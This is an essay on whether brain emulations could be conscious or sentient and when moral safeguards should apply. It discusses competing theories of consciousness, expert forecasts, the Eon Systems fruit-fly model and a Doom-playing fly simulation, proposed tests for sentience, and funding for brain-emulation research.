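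Integrated information theory (IIT) conflicts with Chalmers's argument, as the researcher Michael Cerullo pointed out in a criticism discussed in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018). According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), IIT implies that Φ would gradually fall as digital simulations replaced a person's neurons and their connections, and would become negligible by the end. In the paper's example, the patient is himself an advocate of IIT, and he would keep insisting that he was conscious even though his own theory implied that he wasn't.

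Supporters of IIT can accept this, since they never claimed that what people say is a reliable guide to Φ. But they can't check it by measurement, because nobody can calculate Φ for anything as large as a brain or a data centre. Their verdict on emulation comes from reasoning about how computers are built. Anyone who relied on that verdict to justify painful experiments would be trusting a disputed theory with no independent test.

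### Would brain-like hardware make a difference?

Neuromorphic hardware copies some physical features of nervous systems. Some of these chips communicate in spikes, and others use continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. In some hardware, function is hard to separate from material, much as Seth says it is in brains. When the researcher Adrian Thompson used an evolution-like process to configure chips, some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and he tried to remove this dependence by developing them in fridges.

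The four views differ on whether to run an emulation on such hardware:

| View | Perfect brain model on an ordinary computer | Same model on neuromorphic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious, if the organisation is right | Conscious for the same reason |
| Searle | Running the program isn't enough | Conscious only if the hardware has the brain's causal powers |
| Seth | Unlikely to be conscious | More plausible, especially if the system is also lifelike |
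| IIT | Almost no consciousness | Possibly a great deal, if the physical connections resemble a brain's |

The entry for Seth is based on the abstract of *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, according to which artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. The entry for IIT is an inference from the theory. It wouldn't apply to every chip sold as neuromorphic, because some use one circuit to simulate many neurons.

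None of these views implies that an ordinary computer is more likely to be conscious than neuromorphic hardware running the same model. A laboratory that wanted to avoid creating suffering would therefore have a reason to use ordinary computers, even though neuromorphic chips can use much less energy. A functionalist would see no benefit in this choice but would have no moral objection to it, provided that the laboratory didn't treat it as permission to hurt the emulation.

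### From consciousness to moral status

An emulation could be conscious without being sentient if, for example, it saw colours and heard sounds but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant. No experiment could hurt such a being, and philosophers disagree about whether it would matter morally. A faithful copy of a whole mouse brain would probably be sentient if it were conscious, because it would include the circuits that make an injury hurt. Partial models are much more likely to be conscious without being sentient, because they might include vision and leave out pain.

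Most of the experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* doubted that a computer system could have any welfare without subjective experience. The survey's organisers caution that the answers poorly represented the opposing arguments. Some philosophers base moral status on something other than subjective experience.

One tradition, which goes back to Kant, bases moral status on agency, the ability to weigh reasons and choose one's own goals. A working human emulation could argue with its makers, make plans and refuse an order, so it might qualify even if it felt nothing, unless real agency requires consciousness. A mouse wouldn't qualify, whether living or emulated, so anyone who dismissed an emulated mouse on these grounds would have to dismiss live mice too, which few people are willing to do. On a broader version of the view, wanting things and acting to get them is enough, so living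 mice would qualify, as would an emulated mouse if it really had wants.

Others base moral status on relationships. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have both argued that it depends less on a being's inner properties than on how people live with it and respond to it. On this view, an emulation of somebody's grandmother who remembered the family would probably gain moral status quickly. One of thousands of copies of an emulated mouse in a painkiller trial would have almost none, because nobody would ever meet it. People can apply this approach without a theory of consciousness, which is an advantage. But it would give the least protection to emulations that laboratories create in bulk and delete within the hour, and these need it most.

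A human emulation might therefore have moral status on all three views, while the case for an emulated mouse rests mainly on sentience.

### Why personal identity can wait

People who hope to survive as software need to know whether an upload would be the original person or a new person with the same memories. Many find it easier to believe that someone would survive gradual replacement of his brain than being scanned, destroyed and rebuilt as a program. Chalmers argues that Robot has experiences like Dave's, but Robot could have them without being Dave, so the argument doesn't settle the question.

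We can decide whether an emulation can be wronged without deciding whether it is the same person as the one who was scanned. We already protect newborns without asking whether they are a continuation of anyone. Suppose Dave dies during the scan and a program wakes up in severe pain, believing that it is Dave. Whether the one suffering is Dave or somebody else, whoever is running the program has a strong reason to stop the pain.

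Whether the emulation is the same person as Dave affects some later questions. Dave may have agreed before the scan to take part in painful tests, and his consent carries much less weight if the emulation is a different person. It also affects who owns Dave's house. But these questions arise only if the emulation can have interests.

### What the experts expect

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* in February and March 2025. They recruited 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The other 4 claimed no specific expertise.

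The median participant gave a 90 percent probability that digital minds are possible in principle. The median probability that a particular kind of system could in principle be a digital mind was 88 percent for brain simulations, including whole brain emulations, and 70 percent for machine learning systems such as language models. These figures are not estimates of whether anyone can build an emulation.

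Their median probabilities that somebody will have created a digital mind by a given date were:

| By the end of | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The survey covered only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. An emulated mouse probably wouldn't count, so one could arrive earlier without contradicting these forecasts.

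Participants didn't expect emulation to come first. Each divided 100 percent among the possibilities, so the figures are probabilities rather than shares of experts. The median probability that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation was 15 percent (the mean was 18 percent). Machine learning systems had a median of 50 percent, and 20 percent went to the possibility that nobody ever creates a digital mind. If somebody does create one, the mean figures imply about a 23 percent chance that the first will be a brain simulation.

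The forecasts differed widely between groups. For 2040, the median was about 50 percent among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35 percent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 percent among the professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to prove much, but they have the least professional stake in the subject. Caviola and Saad say the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important. The survey is evidence that people who have thought about the question take emulation seriously, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

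### What Emma's probabilities are about

Saad also helped write the story of Emma, so the survey and the story aren't fully independent. Emma is an unusual emulation because she is an average of thousands of brains, whereas Bradley and Saad define whole brain emulations as systems that mirror the causal structure of "the brain" to a chosen level of detail. She doesn't count as an emulation in the stricter sense, which requires a particular brain to copy.

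This matters because Chalmers's argument starts from a conscious original. Dave is conscious and Robot has the same organisation, so Robot should be conscious too. But nobody has Emma's organisation. A functionalist could still argue that if a living brain wired exactly like hers would be conscious, so is she. That seems reasonable once she can think and talk like a healthy adult. It is much less certain for her early versions, whose processing is so disordered that even Bradley and Saad find it unclear whether they can be conscious.

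They give a probability of at least 50 percent that Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and at least 1 percent for the stronger claim that her interests matter at least as much as an ordinary human's. They base both estimates on today's evidence and set aside the advances in consciousness science in the story.

They point out that Emma would satisfy many proposed markers of consciousness. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scientists based those markers largely on human brains, and we would expect a system modelled on human brains to have them. Seth could agree that Emma has every functional marker and still doubt that she feels anything.

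The 1 percent minimum is easier to defend, because going lower takes great confidence. A sceptic might be 95 percent sure that no software can be conscious, but think that if he is wrong, there is an even chance that Emma's interests would match a human's. His overall probability that they match would then be 5 percent times 50 percent, or 2.5 percent. To get below 1 percent while keeping the even chance, he would have to be more than 98 percent sure that software can't be conscious, which is hard to justify while the theories disagree so sharply. This doesn't settle how people should act on such a small probability.

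### What could change people's minds

Attempts to build emulations would provide some evidence about Seth's claim that brains can't be separated from their biology. The claim will look stronger if models of flies and fish keep failing until researchers add metabolism and drifting chemicals, and weaker if simple neurons and an accurate map of their connections turn out to be enough. Seth also suggests that new statistical measures could show how far the brain's large-scale activity can be predicted without the finer details. This evidence would bear only indirectly on whether an emulation feels anything.

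Brain implants might persuade more people that silicon can support experience, but patients' reports wouldn't show that it can. Suppose surgeons replace part of a woman's visual cortex with a chip, and she says that colours look the same as ever. Most people would probably be convinced, even though a chip that does exactly what her neurons did would lead her to say this whether or not her experience had changed. If she complained that colours had faded, the most likely explanation would be that the chip was faulty.

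The same difficulty affects what an emulation says about itself. Its testimony would still be better evidence than a language model's. A language model has learned from many human descriptions of feelings, so we would expect it to produce similar ones even if it felt nothing. A human emulation would talk about pain because its makers had copied the mechanism that leads humans to do so. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) discusses the argument that such an emulation would have no reason to lie when it claimed to be conscious. The paper finds this argument quite convincing but notes that it overlooks the possibility that experience accompanies the brain's electrical signals while being physically distinct from them. In that case, someone could copy the signals without the experience.

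An example with invented numbers shows how far an emulation's testimony could raise the chance that it is conscious. Suppose you think there is a 60 percent chance that functionalism is true and a 50 percent chance that the modellers have copied the mechanisms that matter. If consciousness requires both, the emulation has a 30 percent chance of being conscious. Now suppose it describes its experiences in detail without prompting, which it would certainly do if the modellers had copied the right mechanisms, but would do only one time in ten if they hadn't. Your confidence that they copied the right mechanisms should rise from 50 to about 91 percent, and the chance that the emulation is conscious should rise to about 55 percent. Further conversation could never raise that chance above 60 percent, because an accurate copy would say the same things whether functionalism was true or false.

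Even this assumes that nobody has tampered with the emulation, as Emma's engineers do with her. If modellers tuned an emulation until it talked like a healthy person, its reports would be little better as evidence than a chatbot's. The most credible reports would come from an emulation built from the brain alone, with no adjustment to what it said about its feelings. An emulated mouse couldn't describe its feelings, so the people running it would have to judge them from its squeaks and behaviour, as they do with live mice.

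## When moral risk would begin on the way to a full emulation

Before anyone emulates a human or even a mouse, researchers will have run many rougher models of smaller animals. Two digital fruit flies, neither close to a faithful emulation, have already raised the question of whether such models can be wronged. In 2026 the head of one company said its digital fly was conscious, and a programmer gave another digital fly a punishment signal whenever its character took damage in a video game.

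### How the 2024 fly model works

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the brain model that the company used. All of its roughly 127,400 neurons follow the same rules:

1. A neuron at rest has a voltage of −52 millivolts.
2. When a neuron fires, each cell it connects to receives an input 1.8 milliseconds later. The strength of the input is the number of synapses joining the two cells, multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. The input raises the voltage if the first neuron is excitatory and lowers it if the neuron is inhibitory.
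3. The input fades within a few milliseconds, and the voltage leaks back towards rest.
4. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

A neuron's voltage *v* and input *g* obey d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*₀))/*T* and d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/*τ*, where *v*₀ is −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds and *τ* is 5 milliseconds. The input fades faster than the voltage can follow it, so a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses or more. With fewer synapses, several spikes must arrive close together.

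The researchers fitted only one constant, the 0.275. A simulated neuron that detects bitterness works exactly like one that moves the feeding tube, except for its connections. With the correct wiring, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated the feeding motor neuron in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 simulation out of 100.

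The network is silent until someone stimulates it, and it has no body, gap junctions or neuropeptides. The model also leaves out:

- the shapes of neurons and the differences between their receptors;
- neurons that signal without spiking;
- hunger, arousal and other internal states;
- learning, since the connection strengths never change.

Some of these omissions caused wrong predictions. A cell type called Usnea helps start feeding in real flies, but the model predicted no such role. Disrupting neuropeptide production in those cells affected the flies' behavior much as silencing the cells did, which suggests that Usnea depends on chemistry missing from the model.

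The missing internal states also matter for ethics. Meschi, Duquenoy and colleagues (2024) report in *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila* that hunger inhibits the dopamine neurons that teach living flies to avoid things. This lets a hungry fly act on its memories of food. The 2024 brain model has no hunger, so a bitter taste has the same effect on it every time.

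### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, the San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and eating. Its chief executive, Andregg, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" and called the result "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

Two days later, Eon Systems explained the method in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates sensory neurons in the 2024 model. The activity spreads through the network. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and the body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

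The brain model controls less of the simulated fly's behavior than the video suggests. It can send commands like "go forward" or "turn left", but separate software, already trained to imitate a fly's gait, moves the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on LessWrong. The essay argues that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would produce much the same video. Eon calls the activity in the fly's visual system "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The company also says it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand.

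The two accuracy figures in circulation, 91 and 95 percent, both appear to come from the 2024 paper, which tested the brain model without a body. Neither measures how closely this fly behaves like a real one. The 91 percent figure matches the model's overall score in its tests against real flies. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* applies the 95 percent figure to the 2024 model. That figure probably comes from one experiment in the 2024 paper, in which Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of cell in real flies and watched whether the feeding tube extended. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95 percent.

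That result is less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 of the 106 cell types made the tube extend. Predicting that none would do so would have been right 87 percent of the time. The model was more accurate than that, and it correctly predicted 10 of the 14. Excluding this experiment, its predictions were 84 percent accurate.

Andregg went further in an interview with The Verge, whose report is reproduced in Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). He said that his group and its academic collaborators think the fly "is conscious in a limited sense, it can smell, see, taste, etc." These examples don't support the claim. A smoke alarm detects smoke without experiencing a smell, and this fly's visual input barely affects its behaviour.

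In the same report, Shahab Bakhtiari, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, said Eon had published too little for others to validate its claims. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, complained that the company still hadn't explained the 91 percent, and added that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the group was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain. Birch objected to the phrase "uploaded animal" because a brain emulation leaves out the rest of the animal. Andregg stood by the claim but conceded that the fly wasn't a perfect replica and said uploading comes in degrees.

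Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington answered with a model of their own. For *The digital sphinx*, they connected the wiring of a worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network between the two until the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might make it walk.

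Peer reviewers welcomed the challenge to Eon but noted that Brunton's team hadn't tried a random or shuffled network in place of the worm's. The experiment shows that a lifelike walk is very poor evidence of a copied brain, but it doesn't prove that the fly's connectome does nothing in Eon's version, which takes its commands from neurons biologists had already linked to turning, walking and grooming. Shiu himself told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

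Whatever his motives for the announcement, Andregg accepted a duty that his critics mostly ignored. He wrote that people who build this technology "have to care about the beings" they create, and he promised the fly a rich environment instead of a test box. But a richer environment can hardly benefit this fly, because it can't form long-term memories or get bored, and its brain activity stops when the input stops.

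### A fly that plays Doom

On 3 September 2026 Janelia, Google and their partners published a paper describing a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. The map covers 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses, according to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026). Unlike the map behind Eon's fly, it includes the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. Anyone can download it, and AI coding tools let people with no background in neuroscience build simulations from it within days.

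Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected a simulation of the map to the 1993 shooting game Doom. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), each frame stimulates 3,335 neurons that respond to brightness and 811 that respond to colour, and the program turns the resulting activity into steps, turns and shots. When the player's character takes damage, the program stimulates two PPL101 dopamine neurons. This changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the part of the brain where flies form memories, according to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*.

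*From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a New York Times account in Business Standard, describes the dopamine as a reward for killing an enemy, but Wormuth, quoted by Infobae, says it follows damage. The difference matters because activating neurons of this group acts as a punishment in living flies. If experimenters activate them while a fly smells something, the fly later avoids that smell.

The punishment shows little sign of working in the game. Wormuth says he has no proof that the model is learning to survive longer, and an earlier version failed tests of conditioning. In a second project, he gave a simulated fly $100 to trade in bitcoin. Fifteen reward neurons responded to profits and two aversive neurons to losses, and after a day the fly had made one dollar. Someone else felt sorry for these simulated flies and built them a heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

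Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, tried to calm concerns by writing flatly that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and that nobody is tormenting them. His reasons are mostly about engineering. A connectome lacks much of what a realistic simulation needs, and most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement through the copied brain. The fly playing Beat Saber, for example, had overlearned a single song and hardly used its eyes. These facts undermine the case that the flies feel anything, but they don't quite prove that the flies feel nothing.

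In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) agrees that the connectome is unlikely to be sentient but still feels uneasy, because the map came from a living animal and he thinks there is a small chance that sentient software will one day descend from it. He asks what people will do with a copied cat or a human baby if they treat a copied fly as a toy. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, and he points out that scientists have already bred and killed countless millions of real flies, but he wants people to begin practising some respect.

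Mineault and Webb disagree less than they seem to, because Mineault is writing about what the models are, while Webb worries mainly about the habits people form while playing with them. Someone could accept everything Mineault says and still prefer that the first widely shared brain simulations didn't involve punishment for fun. But Webb's argument depends on those habits carrying over from digital flies to digital cats. He offers no evidence that they would, and people who swat flies are usually kind to their cats.

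### What a living fly might feel

An emulated fly is unlikely to be sentient if real flies are not, so the moral risk depends heavily on whether they are. Weir, in *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, reports wide agreement that sentience extends to mammals, birds and octopuses but not to single-celled organisms. Scientists disagree about most organisms in between, including insects. British law has recognised crabs and lobsters, which are arthropods like flies, as sentient since 2021. At the sceptical end, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls ties sentience to brain structures found only in primates, which would exclude flies and nearly all other animals.

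People studying whether simple animals are sentient have long looked for competing motives. Charles Darwin noticed that earthworms' sexual passion could overcome their dread of light for a time, and he took their ability to attend to one thing and neglect another as a sign of some kind of mind. Flies show competing motives too. When Shiu and colleagues activated two kinds of aversive taste neuron in living flies, both kinds put the flies off weak sugar, but only the bitter-sensing kind also put them off strong sugar. Strong enough sugar could therefore outweigh the signal from the other kind.

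Flies also learn from punishment, and hunger changes how their punishment neurons behave. Together these facts make it reasonable to take fly sentience seriously, but they don't settle the question, because an animal could in principle weigh tastes and learn from mistakes without feeling anything. Still, giving a live fly an anaesthetic before dissecting it takes very little effort, and seems justified even if flies are fairly unlikely to be sentient.

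### Whether a crude copy inherits the evidence

The 2024 model correctly predicted the experiment with the two aversive tastes, although its neurons are identical and it has no memory, hunger or spontaneous activity. If this kind of trade-off were strong evidence of feeling, we would have to conclude that the model probably feels something too, which is hard to believe of a network that does nothing until someone stimulates it. A better conclusion is that the trade-off is weak evidence by itself, in both the model and the fly. The fly's case is stronger because the fly also learns and has changing internal states.

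The chance that a copy has inherited sentience from the original animal is the product of three probabilities: that the animal is sentient, that software can be sentient, and that the model has kept whatever sentience depends on. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that flies are sentient, a 50 percent chance that software can be, and a one in a thousand chance that a very crude model of a fly has kept what it needs. The model then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sentient. If we are 99 percent sure that mice are sentient and keep the other two probabilities the same, the chance for an equally crude model of a mouse is about 1 in 2,000.

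These numbers are invented, but they show why the choice of animal matters so much. On these assumptions, even a perfect fly model would have at most a 10 percent chance of having inherited sentience, while a mouse model's chance could approach 50 percent. But Mineault notes that wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas learning shapes far more of what the mammalian cortex does. A model built from wiring alone might therefore preserve more of a fly than of a mouse, which would narrow the gap.

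Unlike the 2024 model's connections, the Doom fly's change after punishment. That makes it slightly more like a living fly in a respect that might matter, but a programmer added the rule that changes them, and it hasn't yet been shown to produce learning. The two "aversive" neurons are aversive in a living fly because of what the rest of the fly does with their signal, so the label doesn't make their activity in the model unpleasant.

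### Why a faulty mouse could be worse off than a good one

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That is far more ambitious than most forecasts, but whoever tries first will produce many inaccurate emulations before a good one. The very worst of these would probably feel less than a good copy. A mouse model built like the 2024 fly would be inactive until stimulated and would lack the chemical signals that keep a living mouse awake, so if it resembled any state of a mouse, it would probably be deep anaesthesia.

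A later, better version could be more worrying. Modellers might add continuous activity and wakefulness but not the brain's own opioids, which are neuropeptides that dull pain. An injury to a living mouse causes pain and then triggers some relief, but the emulation might have nothing to reduce the pain. If its connections never changed, it might also be unable to get used to the pain, though it would at least not learn to dread the next injury.

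The missing body creates another danger. A mouse's brain constantly receives signals about its blood, lungs and stomach, and the modellers have to choose a value for each signal. A bad choice could leave the emulation permanently hungry or short of breath, with no food or air in its world that would help.

An emulated mouse might be in pain and have no way of showing it. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon's model uses only a handful of them. If researchers connected an emulated mouse to a body in the same way, with one output for walking and another for eating, no output would produce a squeak or a limp. Software trained on healthy mice would keep the legs moving smoothly whatever was happening in the brain. Carboncopies, which wants emulation to succeed, makes the related criticism that controlling the body of Eon's fly from outside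 is not enough, because memory and emotion matter too.

Nobody has built such a mouse, so this argument is untested. If it is right, the risk doesn't rise steadily with accuracy, and may be greatest in versions accurate enough to feel something but not yet accurate enough to regulate it. A laboratory that protects its emulation only once it passes an accuracy test would leave out the versions most likely to need protection.

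### What could trigger safeguards

Some of the most obvious signs of moral risk are nearly useless. A large number of neurons is weak evidence, since the 2024 human-scale simulation had 86 billion neurons but its wiring was mostly guessed. Lifelike movement is no better, because a worm's connectome can make a fly's body walk. A developer's opinion that its own creation is conscious doesn't help much either.

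Inspectors would learn more from tests inside the model:

| Sign | Test | Fly models so far |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of its own | Stop all stimulation and see whether the network goes quiet | The 2024 model goes quiet |
| Internal states | Give the same stimulus when the model is "hungry" and when it is "fed" | Largely missing, according to Eon Systems |
| Lasting aversion | Pair a harmless cue with punishment, then present the cue alone | An earlier Doom fly failed tests of conditioning |
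| Widespread effects of harm | See whether an injury changes feeding, movement and learning together | Trade-offs between tastes in one feeding circuit |
| Dependence on the copied wiring | Shuffle the connections and see whether the behaviour survives | Feeding in the 2024 model depends on it; unclear for Eon's fly |

The last test shows whether the behaviour comes from the copied brain, and isn't itself a sign of sentience. If the behaviour doesn't come from the copied brain, it gives no reason to think the model has inherited anything from the animal. The other four are stronger together than separately, because a programmer could add any one of them to an ordinary video game.

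There is a precedent for using physiological evidence, as well as behaviour, to judge whether a being feels pain. Until the 1980s, surgeons commonly operated on newborn babies without anaesthesia, partly because they assumed that newborns felt no meaningful pain. Newborns cry, but doctors could dismiss crying as a reflex. Weir attributes the change in 1987 to campaigns by mothers and to growing physiological evidence, such as electrical activity in the cortex and sharp rises in stress hormones.

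For insects, it seems reasonable to wait until a model shows several of the signs together before treating it as a moral risk. No published fly model does, so the Doom fly doesn't need ethical review. If one did, Sandberg's rule would protect it only as much as a live fly, which gets almost no protection.

Safeguards should start earlier for mammals, because their sentience is hardly in doubt and a faulty copy might be in a worse state than a good one. They could begin the first time anyone runs a mammal model that combines continuous activity with the circuits for pain, fear or bodily need, whether or not it behaves like the animal. A model that only predicts how a mouse's visual system responds to films would not trigger them. A model of the whole cortex would be a harder case, because scientists disagree about whether sentience depends mainly on the cortex. Inspectors would probably have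 to check what else the modellers had attached to it.

Developers would then have a reason to design emulations that don't trigger the rule. If they left the pain circuits out of a mouse emulation built for vision research, the rule would have served its purpose. If they kept those circuits but stopped the emulation from learning, it might still be in pain even though it would fail the test for lasting aversion. The trigger for mammals therefore shouldn't require evidence of learning. Eon says it is drafting a framework for grading how faithful emulations are, which would help buyers and scientists compare them. The same grades shouldn't be used to decide which emulations to protect, because a badly made mouse emulation would get a low grade but could suffer the most.

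## Whether large spending raises moral questions of its own

Whether the spending is wrong depends first on what it funds. Very little of the money in this field pays for emulation itself. Most goes to general neuroscience or to AI modelled on the brain, and a donor who pays to scan volunteers' brains runs almost no risk of creating an emulated mouse that suffers.

### What the money buys

The smallest known sum went to the work closest to emulation: a $3.5 million seed round, joined by the investment firm Untapped Ventures, for Eon Systems, the company behind the "uploaded" fly. E11 Bio, which develops cheaper ways to map the brain's wiring, has donors that include Eric and Wendy Schmidt, according to Convergent Research's *E11 Bio*, but its budget is unclear. A $50 million commitment announced by Schmidt Futures (2023) went to Convergent Research's whole group of research organisations,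 including two new ones that work on drugs and disease, so it is not E11's budget.

The biggest private commitments come from the Astera Institute, a nonprofit founded by the biologist Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over ten years for neuroscience. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, then promised more than $1 billion over ten years for AI research inspired by the brain. Forbes reports that the two sums are separate (*This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint*, 2026).

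| Kind of work | Project | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation proper | Eon Systems | $3.5 million seed round | Emulating a mouse |
| Brain mapping | E11 Bio | Unknown | Cheaper wiring maps of mammal brains |
| General neuroscience, including mapping | NIH BRAIN Initiative | $321 million in 2025; about $429 million in 2026 | Research tools, cell atlases, wiring maps, therapies |
| General neuroscience | Astera's neuroscience division | Over $600 million, promised over ten years | Learning how the brain produces experience |
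| Brain-inspired AI | Astera's AGI division | Over $1 billion, promised over ten years | AI built on principles found in brains |
| Imaging models | Stanford's digital twin | Undisclosed | Predicting human brain activity from scans |
| Imaging models | Digital Brain Project | $15 million | Predicting human brain activity from scans |

Astera has pledged an average of about $160 million a year. Congress funds BRAIN, the US government's main programme for new brain research tools, one year at a time.

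The two imaging projects are easy to confuse. Stanford's project, listed in the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's November 2026 news, will collect brain recordings for five years. The Digital Brain Project (2026) belongs to the Rothschild Hospital Foundation in Paris, the Université de Montréal and Meta. It chose nine teams from 58 applications, and each team can get up to $500,000 to collect human brain data. Brain scans are too coarse for either project to produce an emulation.

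### Is it half a billion dollars a year?

In their overview for funders, Zanichelli and colleagues put global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, or about 1 percent of the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The percentage is right, since NIH had $47.035 billion in fiscal year 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the $0.5 billion estimate is almost certainly too low.

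According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, BRAIN received $620 million in 2022 and $680 million in 2023. It received $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, bringing the four-year total to about $2 billion. If the world had spent only $10 billion on basic neuroscience in 20 years, this one American programme would have spent a fifth of it in four years. Some of BRAIN's money goes to therapies and devices, but NIH also funds a great deal of neuroscience outside BRAIN.

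A correct total is hard to find. NIH doesn't budget by research category, and one project can count towards several, according to NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)*. Zanichelli and colleagues may have meant something narrower, such as mapping and large-scale recording, but their overview doesn't explain the figure.

They use it to argue that any new funder can have "outsized impact". That claim is doubtful for neuroscience but much more plausible for emulation. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. If each costs $200,000 a year, which is a guess, the field costs less than $100 million a year, and a donor as rich as McCaleb could double that spending.

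### The Human Brain Project

Europe has already funded an attempt to simulate a brain before the science was ready. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, said in a 2009 TED talk that building a human brain was not impossible and could happen within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of its two flagship research programmes. The headline budget was about €1 billion, but the project cost about €600 million, of which the European Union paid roughly €400 million.

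Within a year, in July 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter of protest to the Commission. They thought the project was too narrow and badly governed, and they objected that its leaders had cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from the core plan. They threatened a boycott and asked the Commission to move the money to broader neuroscience grants if an independent review couldn't fix these problems. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015, and Markram and two colleagues lost executive control.

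The project then put shared research tools ahead of a single simulated brain. By the time it ended in 2023, its researchers had made a detailed atlas of the human brain and personalised brain models that doctors were testing for epilepsy surgery. Cortex Signals' *EBRAINS* calls EBRAINS, a digital platform for sharing brain data and models, the project's most important legacy. A second phase of the platform was due to run until 2026. These are useful results, but nobody had simulated a human brain in the way Markram promised.

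The project also had an ethics programme from the start. Its staff consulted the public and wrote opinions on privacy and military uses, and some of its researchers worked on consciousness. In 2019 Cyriel Pennartz, Michele Farisco and Kathinka Evers proposed signs of consciousness in animals and machines, including goal-directed behaviour, memory for past events and susceptibility to illusions. Such a list could help a laboratory decide whether a simulation might be conscious, but not what to do next. The project never came close enough to a conscious simulation to have to make that decision.

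In an essay for *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Schons replies that conditions have changed since Blue Brain began, because researchers now have reconstructions of insect brains and much richer data. He is right about the data, but the letter also criticized how the project was run, and better data doesn't fix that.

### Paying to create a possible victim

A successful brain emulation project might create a being that its staff then harm. Most of the expensive science to which supporters compare emulation, such as fusion reactors, colliders and space telescopes, doesn't raise this concern. A fusion reactor can waste money if it fails, and might harm its workers if it is badly run, but it isn't a being that can be wronged. The closest comparisons are in biology, where scientists breed mice to develop tumours and grow brain organoids that might feel something.

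The moral questions depend very little on how much is spent. Suppose a foundation spends $1 billion on a mouse emulation and publishes the file. On the estimates given earlier, an hour of running the mouse would then cost a student $7 to $33. If the mouse can suffer, the student could do something seriously wrong for that amount. The foundation would share the blame, because it could easily have foreseen that somebody would do this. Spending the same $1 billion on a wiring map that nobody ever ran would create no victim.

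Astera's neuroscience division raises the question more directly than most funders do, although it isn't building an emulation. Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* describes the division's ultimate mission as taking "consciousness from evolved to engineered". The division hopes to learn whether a mind could move to a different physical material. Metzinger's proposed moratorium on research that aims at artificial consciousness would probably cover some of this work.

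But Astera also wants to find out how to tell whether any system, biological or artificial, is conscious, which regulators badly need to know. A good enough theory of what produces experience would help people both detect it and create it, so a donor may not be able to fund detection alone. The order still matters, because Astera could test its theory on living brains, where the subject is already conscious, long before anyone used it to design a conscious machine.

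### Data that nobody can take back

Programmers had simulations running within days of Janelia publishing its map of the male fly's nervous system. Even if Janelia removed the map from its website, it couldn't remove the copies. That hardly matters for a fly, but it would matter much more for a mouse, and more still for a person.

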